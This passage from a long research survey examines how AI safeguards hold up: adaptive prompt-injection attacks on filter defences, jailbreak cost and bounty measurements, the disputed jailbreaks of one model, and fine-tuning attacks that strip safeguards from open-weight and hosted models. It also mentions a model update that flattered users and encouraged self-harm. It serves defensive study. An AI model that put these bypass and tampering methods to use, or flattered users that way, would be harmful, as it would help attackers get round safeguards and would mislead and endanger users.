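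For seven other defences, they ran both an old attack template and their own adaptive attack on the same system. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an assistant that reads messages and files where an attacker may have hidden instructions.

| Defence | Old attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
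| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

(The median counts only cases where the attack succeeded within 800 tries. For Protect AI, the researchers left out attacks that the filter made impossible by mistakenly redacting the information the attacker wanted.)

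MELON and PIGuard both stopped the old attack completely, but those perfect scores were misleading. PIGuard made attacks harder, though 46 tries is very few for an automated attacker, and the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place. The old attack also never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, yet the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time.

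The study is less direct evidence about jailbreaks than its headline suggests. Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defences, Circuit Breakers and RPO, on harmful requests from the user. RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, failed 98% of the time. They tested the other ten against prompt injection. The attackers also had advantages that an ordinary user lacks, including access to the filters' confidence scores. The researchers wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure the resources a real attacker would need.

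Most importantly, Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to the defences but never let the defenders respond. Peng and colleagues tested the reverse, with a defender responding to attacks that stay the same. Both results can be true, because a filter may be easy to break and its developer may still stop that particular attack a day later.

### How a good patch leads to a misleading score

The final model from Wang and colleagues looks very different depending on who attacks it. Six types of attack that it had seen in training never succeeded. The attacker that the researchers had trained succeeded on 7% of requests. An outside method called Simple Adaptive Attack, which they had kept out of training, succeeded on 38%, down from 100% before any retraining and 96% after the first round. (These last figures come from a strict grader. Another grader had judged that the original model already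 resisted most of these attacks.)

All three scores describe the same patched model, and a reader who saw only the first would think nothing was left to fix. A static evaluation after a patch creates a false sense of security because it tests the attacks the developer has just fixed. This happens sooner when each patch takes little work, since a developer can then work through a public list of jailbreaks in days.

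Replaying old attacks remains useful because it shows whether earlier patches still work, and it may give a fair idea of how a filter will handle people who reuse old jailbreaks. But the result creates false security if someone takes it as a forecast of what a new attacker could do.

The twelve defences give only partial support to the idea that easy patching causes the problem. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON don't patch particular known attacks, yet they failed about as badly as the defences that trained on such attacks. The original evaluations weren't all static, either. Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. Its designers had tried some adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case with an attacker that kept learning from its failures.

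## Jailbreaks on deployed models: no final fix, but rising cost

Attackers and defenders of commercial chatbots both keep adapting, and nobody expects jailbreaks to disappear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, says that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company, which makes the Claude models, aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. Several groups have now measured the hours, queries or dollars needed to produce one.

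### How a classifier safeguard works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described the basic design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developer writes a "constitution" of rules about which content to block and which to allow. For weapons, the rules have to separate a synthesis route for a nerve agent from ordinary chemistry homework. Language models write many example conversations that fit the rules, and the developer trains smaller models on them as classifiers. One classifier screens the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway. The developer chooses the classifier score at which blocking starts, and a stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

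After somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the classifier on variants of it, as Peng and colleagues did, or rewrite the rules, which helps when the classifier blocks too much. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a finer one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to let harmless biology through.

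Extra examples don't help much if the classifier lacks the text it needs to recognize an attack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers beat the 2025 design by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone. The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with its prompt. This change helps against many more attacks than retraining on one reported prompt, because a whole family of attacks relied on the prompt and answer being checked separately.

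It also cost about 50% more to run than the design it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues brought the cost back down in two ways. A cheap classifier now reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a more accurate one. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. They also added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals the main model already computes while writing, so it adds very little cost.

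The finished system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The 2025 system added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, so the new one probably adds around 1%, though this estimate combines figures from different setups. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, whereas the 2025 system had refused 0.38%.

### Counting hours and queries

In 2025, participants in a public challenge spent about 3,700 hours attacking a model protected by the original classifiers and found one universal jailbreak. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts against the 2026 system, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

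Those totals don't show an improvement by themselves. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a team would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also compare how often attackers found a high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

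| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None from paid participants |

(Here a universal jailbreak answers all eight questions. The last row is the version before the linear probe.)

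The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally secure, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four. Pooling the two newer designs lowers that probability to about 8%. The payment scheme and the questions also changed for the third design. So the exchange classifier is probably harder to beat, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues say the finished system did better than all three designs on both this rate and the shortest time to find a vulnerability.

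The 3,700 hours from the challenge are the total time spent by all participants, including the many who found nothing. The 27 hours in the table cover only the participants who succeeded, and are based on their own estimates. A beginner should expect to need closer to 3,700 hours and a specialist closer to 27, so a company that quotes the total makes its system sound too difficult for people who could break it in a working week.

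Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions, first normally and then inside two of the successful attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Someone who needs correct instructions for something dangerous may get wrong ones and have no way of telling. But the difference between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggests that an attacker who keeps looking will find one that reduces accuracy less.

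Specialists outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In early 2026, researchers reported that an automated attack had succeeded against two leading safeguards. They recommended monitoring across many queries instead of judging each one alone.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

Anthropic's figures are for a system it built itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks many companies' models, reports its own measurements in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long.

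The expert looked up and applied an already public weakness to break the first system, but had to invent a new attack for the second. One would expect this difference when a developer patches known jailbreaks. Patching removes the attacks that anyone can copy, so the effort needed to break the system jumps to that of original work. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

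Even so, it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the seven hours were only a delay. The gain was also limited to the best-defended systems and topics. The same model could be much easier to break on requests unrelated to biology, partly because companies train some of their classifiers for a single kind of misuse. And the comparison involves two different systems, so it doesn't show one developer's progress from patch to patch.

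The Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute concludes that safeguards are strong mostly where companies have worked on building and testing them. Nobody measured that effort directly, so the correlation only rules out capability as the main explanation, but the conclusion fits what the Institute saw when it worked with developers. If it is right, making jailbreaks harder will take deliberate work by companies, not just more capable models.

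### A price for each model

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how its researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking. The cost is what an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal attack.

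The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost of developing a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across every subject. That cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak for hacking alone cost $24 on Grok 4.5. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

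All of these prices could be too high. The researchers chose their roughly 1,500 combined attacks beforehand, so the evaluation was broad but static. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, and contrasts it with adaptive attacks. On some models, letting an expert guide the choice of techniques produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. However, the figures leave out the attacker's own time and the cost of writing the software.

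Even if the $14,000 figure is accurate, that cost might not deter everybody. The safety case discussed below covers lone novices with up to $30,000 to spend. No leaderboard can measure whether such a person would risk nearly half of that on a search that may find nothing.

An attacker can also switch to a model with weaker defences. Under Majumdar and Chavan's condition, deterrence gets easier as the value of an exploit falls, and breaking Fable 5 is worth little if the attacker can get the same answer from Grok for $58. High jailbreak costs therefore mainly protect abilities that only the best-defended models have. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with a known defence, already running in another company's product. The vulnerable models are like the Android phones that went without a fix for Stagefright, in that a fix exists but has not been installed.

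Replaying old jailbreaks shows a similar gap between generations. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of known attacks, found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is incomplete because access to the model ended during the test. These figures show that Anthropic has blocked most of the attacks on a public list, but they don't measure how much effort a new attack takes.

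### How much misuse fits between two patches

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to turn figures like these into an estimate of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example covers a novice who needs an assistant's help over weeks or months to cause large-scale harm.

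The central assumption is that safeguards cost the novice time. Let r be the number of harmful requests that the assistant has answered, Q the number per day that the novice would make if there were no safeguards, and E(r) the total time spent getting round the safeguards for those r answers. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after time t without and with safeguards. The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later by E(r). Some people will have given up by then. The yearly risk is

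R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards help only to the extent that they push success beyond the point where people stop.

Patching works through E(r). The hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks through a bounty, watches the internet for others, adds them all to the training data, and updates the models every 24 hours. A jailbreak then lasts at most a day after somebody notices it, so the effect of patching depends on how many useful answers the novice can get in a day. Clymer and colleagues suppose that experts estimate three, because the novice has to act on each answer before the next question makes sense.

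In testing, a hired attacker who finds a universal jailbreak could get answers to every test question in an afternoon, before any patch arrives, which would make the safeguards look far weaker than they are. So during the test the developer patches after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

Suppose a novice needs 90 answers for a project and gets through three a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. Each new jailbreak takes seven hours to find, as on the better system that the UK AI Security Institute tested, and works until the next patch. With daily patching, each jailbreak yields three answers, so the novice needs 30 jailbreaks and 210 hours of searching. That adds about 26 eight-hour days, so the novice has the same chance of success on about day 56 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards.

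| Change to the example | Jailbreaks needed | Hours of searching |
|---|---|---|
| None (daily patches, seven hours per jailbreak) | 30 | 210 |
| Patches arrive weekly | 5 | 35 |
| Patches arrive every 30 days | 1 | 7 |
| Each jailbreak takes 10 minutes | 30 | 5 |
| Each patch stops only one version, and a new version takes 30 minutes | 30 | 21.5 |
| The project needs only three answers | 1 | 7 |

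Daily patching multiplies the time an attacker needs by 30 here, a large gain from a routine update, but the total still depends on how long each jailbreak takes to find. If one takes 10 minutes, patching every day raises the attacker's work for the month from 10 minutes to five hours. The fifth row shows the effect of patches with poor reach. The first jailbreak still takes seven hours, but the attacker gets past each later patch by altering it, which removes nine tenths of the benefit of daily patching.

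The limit of three useful answers a day is probably the weakest assumption. A novice who can guess most of the questions in advance could collect all 90 answers on the day the first jailbreak works, so the speed of patching would hardly matter. A jailbreak that nobody reports and no classifier flags can also last the whole project.

In case patching fails altogether, Clymer and colleagues have their developer promise to restore the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In one simulation with made-up parameters, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary and the whole model highly uncertain. Like Peng and colleagues, they think patches would probably come too late for the fastest harms, and they leave that problem open.

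### The claims against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that route risky requests to an older model. Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and announced that the model was free of its restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was public information.

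Anthropic was judging its own product, but much of this disagreement over whether Fable 5 was broken is about what counts as a jailbreak. Talking a model out of a refusal qualifies if a jailbreak is any input that gets the model past a safeguard, but it may not if the attacker must also gain something dangerous.

A second claim had larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon had found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but would respond when asked to fix it. On 12 June, after officials learned of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

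Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's response after the government lifted the order on 30 June. The technique had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

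Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon paper, had argued that no such repair was worth making. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. Fortune (2026) reports her view that the model's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using the technique.

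The new classifier mostly supports her claim, which was that blocking the prompts would make the model worse at legitimate work, not that Anthropic would be unable to block them. Anthropic reports that the model did get worse, though it hasn't published by how much. Patchability includes how much a fix harms normal use, so this jailbreak was only partly patchable. The obstacle was the overlap between attack and defence in computer security. Better engineering may reduce false alarms, but it can't make a request to repair code look different when an attacker sends it. The 99% figure comes from testing the reported technique, so it gives little idea of how the classifier handles variations.

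Another claim followed two days after the model's return. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relays a thread by the researcher Vitto Rivabella, who said he had partly bypassed the safeguards. He reported that he needed many reworded requests and that the safeguards remained hard to bypass reliably. If his account is accurate, the jailbreak was laborious and unreliable, as Anthropic had said it was aiming to make them.

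The dispute left developers and governments without an agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that revealed the software flaw Log4Shell would have scored high in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

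A company can respond quickly to a jailbreak only if it hears about it. Anthropic has a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and says it will begin work on the most severe as soon as it has confirmed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets assessors raise the rating of one that exploits something so basic to the model that a patch would take a long time.

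## Weight tampering: safeguards that cannot be updated after release

A company that hosts its model can block a newly reported jailbreak within a day, but it loses that option once it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because every downloaded copy keeps working.

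OpenAI could publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but nobody would have to use it. Someone who wants weapon instructions from the model is happy with the version they have. They can switch off any filter that came with it and try as many attacks as they like on their own computer, where nobody sees the failed attempts or closes their account.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model of deterrence, releasing the weights sets the repair rate μ to zero. The condition mμ ≥ vr/c then fails for any exploit with any value, however quickly the developer learns of it. This slightly overstates the problem, because an exploit for an old AI model loses value as better ones appear. But without repairs, the developer can deter attackers only by making tampering difficult from the start. Casper and colleagues expect safeguards to do no more than this, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can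 undo any of them.

### Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. Each step adjusts the weights slightly. A few steps are often enough to undo a model's refusals of harmful requests, because refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in the weights. Developers can try to make the refusals harder to undo or try to remove the knowledge.

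Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model. A typical method runs dangerous text through the model and adjusts the weights until the internal signals for that text look like random noise, while keeping the signals for harmless text the same. Researchers often check the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons, not weapon-making itself. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

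Fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of unlearning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested the unlearning method RMU on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RMU cut the model's score on the biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, but after fine-tuning attacks the score averaged 64.9%.

### Training against simulated tampering

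Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a sturdier safeguard, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), in August 2024. It applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights. The developer first gives the model an ordinary unlearning safeguard, then trains it in two loops. In the inner loop, the developer attacks a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning. In the outer loop, the developer checks how much the attacked copy has recovered and adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less. The outer loop runs 750 times, with attacks drawn from a varied set:

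minimise over θ: λ₁ × [average over attacks of L_attack(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_attack is low when the attacked model still can't predict dangerous text. L_keep is low when the original model predicts harmless text well and its internal signals for that text have barely changed. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Tracing a change to θ through all 64 steps of the attack would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights.

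The definition of L_attack mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They then rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, which held back the simulated attacks for their whole length.

TAR's average score on the biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 35.2% over 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. This resistance came with an average loss of 10.6 percentage points in general knowledge. TAR did less to protect refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

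Nobody can patch a released model, but Tamirisa and colleagues patched TAR while developing it. Some of the 26 attacks had broken earlier versions. They also report that they could repair particular remaining weaknesses, and that they expected later work to do so easily.

### Claims and breaks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested TAR and an earlier safeguard, RepNoise, which also turns the model's signals for harmful text into noise. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) retested TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to arrange the weights so that changes that improve the model on harmful text make it worse at everything else.

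| Safeguard | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 2024: still refuses over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples | December 2024: about as harmful as the undefended model in the worst of five runs (Qi and colleagues) |
| TAR | August 2024: two attacks leave the biology score near 25%, and a third raises it to about 45% | December 2024: all three attacks exceed 60% in their best run (Qi and colleagues) |
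| SEAM | 2025: designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model | May 2026: harmful answers rise from 2% to 73% without any fine-tuning (Kuo and colleagues) |

Qi and colleagues broke both RepNoise and TAR with very small changes to the original tests. The RepNoise tests had presented the training examples in the same order every time, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. They did the same with three of TAR's own attacks, using its code. The original papers' figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate but a poor guide to the worst case. An attacker who has the weights can keep the best of many runs. If each independent run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%.

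Some of TAR's protection also came from a weakness in the attacks. Qi and colleagues found that retraining a TAR model often became unstable in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could recover any knowledge. Attacks that started more steadily succeeded far more reliably. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar early disruption with their first definition of L_attack and had changed the definition to avoid it. The effect resembles gradient masking in image classifiers.

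TAR also harmed the model's normal performance more than was first apparent. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, the undefended model scored 74% and the TAR model about 5%. The TAR model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

The TAR team patched an earlier model and released a second version, but anyone who had downloaded the first could go on using it. The first version scored about 25% on the biology questions in the usual test format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format, without any tampering. The TAR team had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities, and removed it for the second version. That version no longer had the weakness but was much more likely to produce garbled answers about ordinary biology.

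Qi and colleagues quote the original paper by Tamirisa and colleagues as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues later reduced that claim to hundreds of steps in a revised version.

TAR and SEAM were both built to stop attackers who fine-tune the model, but someone with the weights can attack it in other ways, as Kuo and colleagues did. On the harmful questions used for SEAM in the table, the same attacks raised TAR's rate from 5% to 26% and the undefended model's from 13% to 85%. TAR therefore still gave real protection here, while SEAM gave little. Kuo and colleagues also propose an addition to the training that reduces the attacks' success by 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 conference, also argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

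### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data before this stage began.

Their filter has two parts. The first passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list (such as "pathogen") and flags the rest. About 92% of documents pass. The second is a small classifier that removes the flagged documents it labels dangerous. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document.

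They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did poorly on dangerous biology but as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had survived.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. This soon undid the jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the filtered subject. The difference makes sense if Circuit Breakers hides knowledge that almost any retraining can uncover. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge, so an attacker has to train it on the subject.

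Teaching it may not cost much, though. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the price at about $200. Its author knows of no rigorous study of how the price changes with model size. Only one person has to pay it, because they can then share the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Finding the right training text might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how big an obstacle it is.

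An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. The danger is limited because someone who has already found the right scientific paper could read it without the model's help.

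Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Anthropic tried filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, without harming useful abilities. But OpenAI found that the filtering it applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They suspect that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field and worst on general habits, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

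Filtering looks less durable in models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. But the missing sequences are public, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that in practice such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the filtered model may already contain useful signals.

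In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an assessment of filtering in open-weight protein models. It found the method effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". This is a reason not to assume that the 10,000-step result from O'Brien and colleagues will carry over to other models, though it doesn't contradict that result, because they tested a different kind of model.

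Filtering is also the hardest of these safeguards to correct, even before release. A developer may not notice a mistake in the filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Yet filtering has resisted fine-tuning better than TAR, which its designers could keep testing and repairing.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

These safeguards are hard to compare from their original papers because each team chose its own attacks and measures. Casper and colleagues note that designers often report resistance to thousands or more harmful training examples, but that the best safeguards have lasted only several hundred training steps when outsiders tested them.

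Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (February 2026) introduced *TamperBench*, a shared set of tests for resistance to tampering. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra safeguards, including TAR and Circuit Breakers. Another language model scored the answers to harmful questions from 0 (useless) to 1 (willing, specific and convincing).

For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings. They selected the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Without this rule, a model that agreed to everything but had become too incompetent to help would count as a success for the attacker. Under one attack, for example, a model's general score fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

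All 21 models ended with a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for its own business may weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

TAR and CRL (a relative of Circuit Breakers) did best among the five extra safeguards, though neither did well. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but the model's general ability score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. CRL preserved the model's general ability and reduced the harm score after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

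Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven safeguards to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and a small share of harmful examples. Booster, a safeguard the researchers had tuned for this attack, cut the harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, no safeguard in this comparison brought the score below 0.82.

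The benchmark covers safeguards that make models refuse, so it does not test filtering. Most of the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to tamper with.

Few developers seem to run tests like these before release. Casper and colleagues' review, in its August 2026 version, covers the technical reports of ten popular open-weight language models from 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tampering tests, published in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). None of the ten reports mentions training the model to resist tampering. The reviewers chose the models in October 2025, so newer releases may be better, and some developers may run tests without publishing them. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't fix problems it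 discovers in weights it has already released.

### The same attack on the developer's servers

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy, and the customer uses it through the company's servers. The attacker's aim is the same as with an open-weight model, but the company can inspect the uploads, change the training and screen the finished model's outputs. Hossain and colleagues point out that two classes of defence depend on this control, those that intervene during fine-tuning and those that repair the model afterwards.

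In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested hosted fine-tuning services for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, which offered the Anthropic model, screened the uploaded examples, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Fine-tuning removed the safeguards from all three companies' models, which then gave detailed answers to almost any harmful request. It cost about $50 on average.

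Screening did limit what an attacker could upload. On Google's service, an attack that did not have to pass screening produced a more harmful model than one designed to pass it, by about 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 10 to 20 on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. So the same screening would have protected the older model far better than the newer one.

This was a single round of attack, and the companies had no chance to respond. A host that discovers such an attack can delete the customer's model, close the account, retrain the upload filter on the examples that got through, and put classifier safeguards around fine-tuned models. Before the attack was known, the hosted models were about as easy to break as the released ones, so hosting helps only once the company notices the attack. Murphy and colleagues' results don't show how soon that would be.

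### Is the verdict on released weights clearer?

If the ability to patch attacks explains false security, researchers studying released weights should have reached a lasting conclusion early. They did so for ordinary refusal training, showing by 2023 that a little fine-tuning removes it, and every later test has had the same result.

RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards designed to resist tampering, looked strong at publication, but both failed within months when other researchers varied the attack slightly. SEAM, another such safeguard, failed against attacks that its designers had not considered. This pattern should not occur where nobody can patch, so it counts against the claim that easy patching of single attacks decides whether an arms race converges.

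A supporter could reply that the designers patched their methods before publication, as the TAR team certainly did. That reply applies the claim to methods rather than released models. It also explains only some of the cases, because RepNoise and SEAM rest on different ideas and neither is a patched version of TAR.

Fixed weights do make it easier to resolve disagreements about test results. Qi and colleagues could download the same TAR model that its designers had tested, run the same code and find out exactly why their results differed. Outsiders can't do that with a hosted chatbot that changes without notice. A successful attack on a released model is strong evidence because anyone can repeat it on identical weights and the developer can't make it obsolete.

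A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one because the result depends heavily on the training settings. The safeguard may be a real defence, or its designers may have tested it with settings under which the attack happens not to work. Qi and colleagues found that the order of the training examples could decide the outcome. Researchers can therefore agree quickly that a safeguard has failed, but may wait a long time for good reason to believe that one has succeeded. They are still waiting in the case of filtering for language models.

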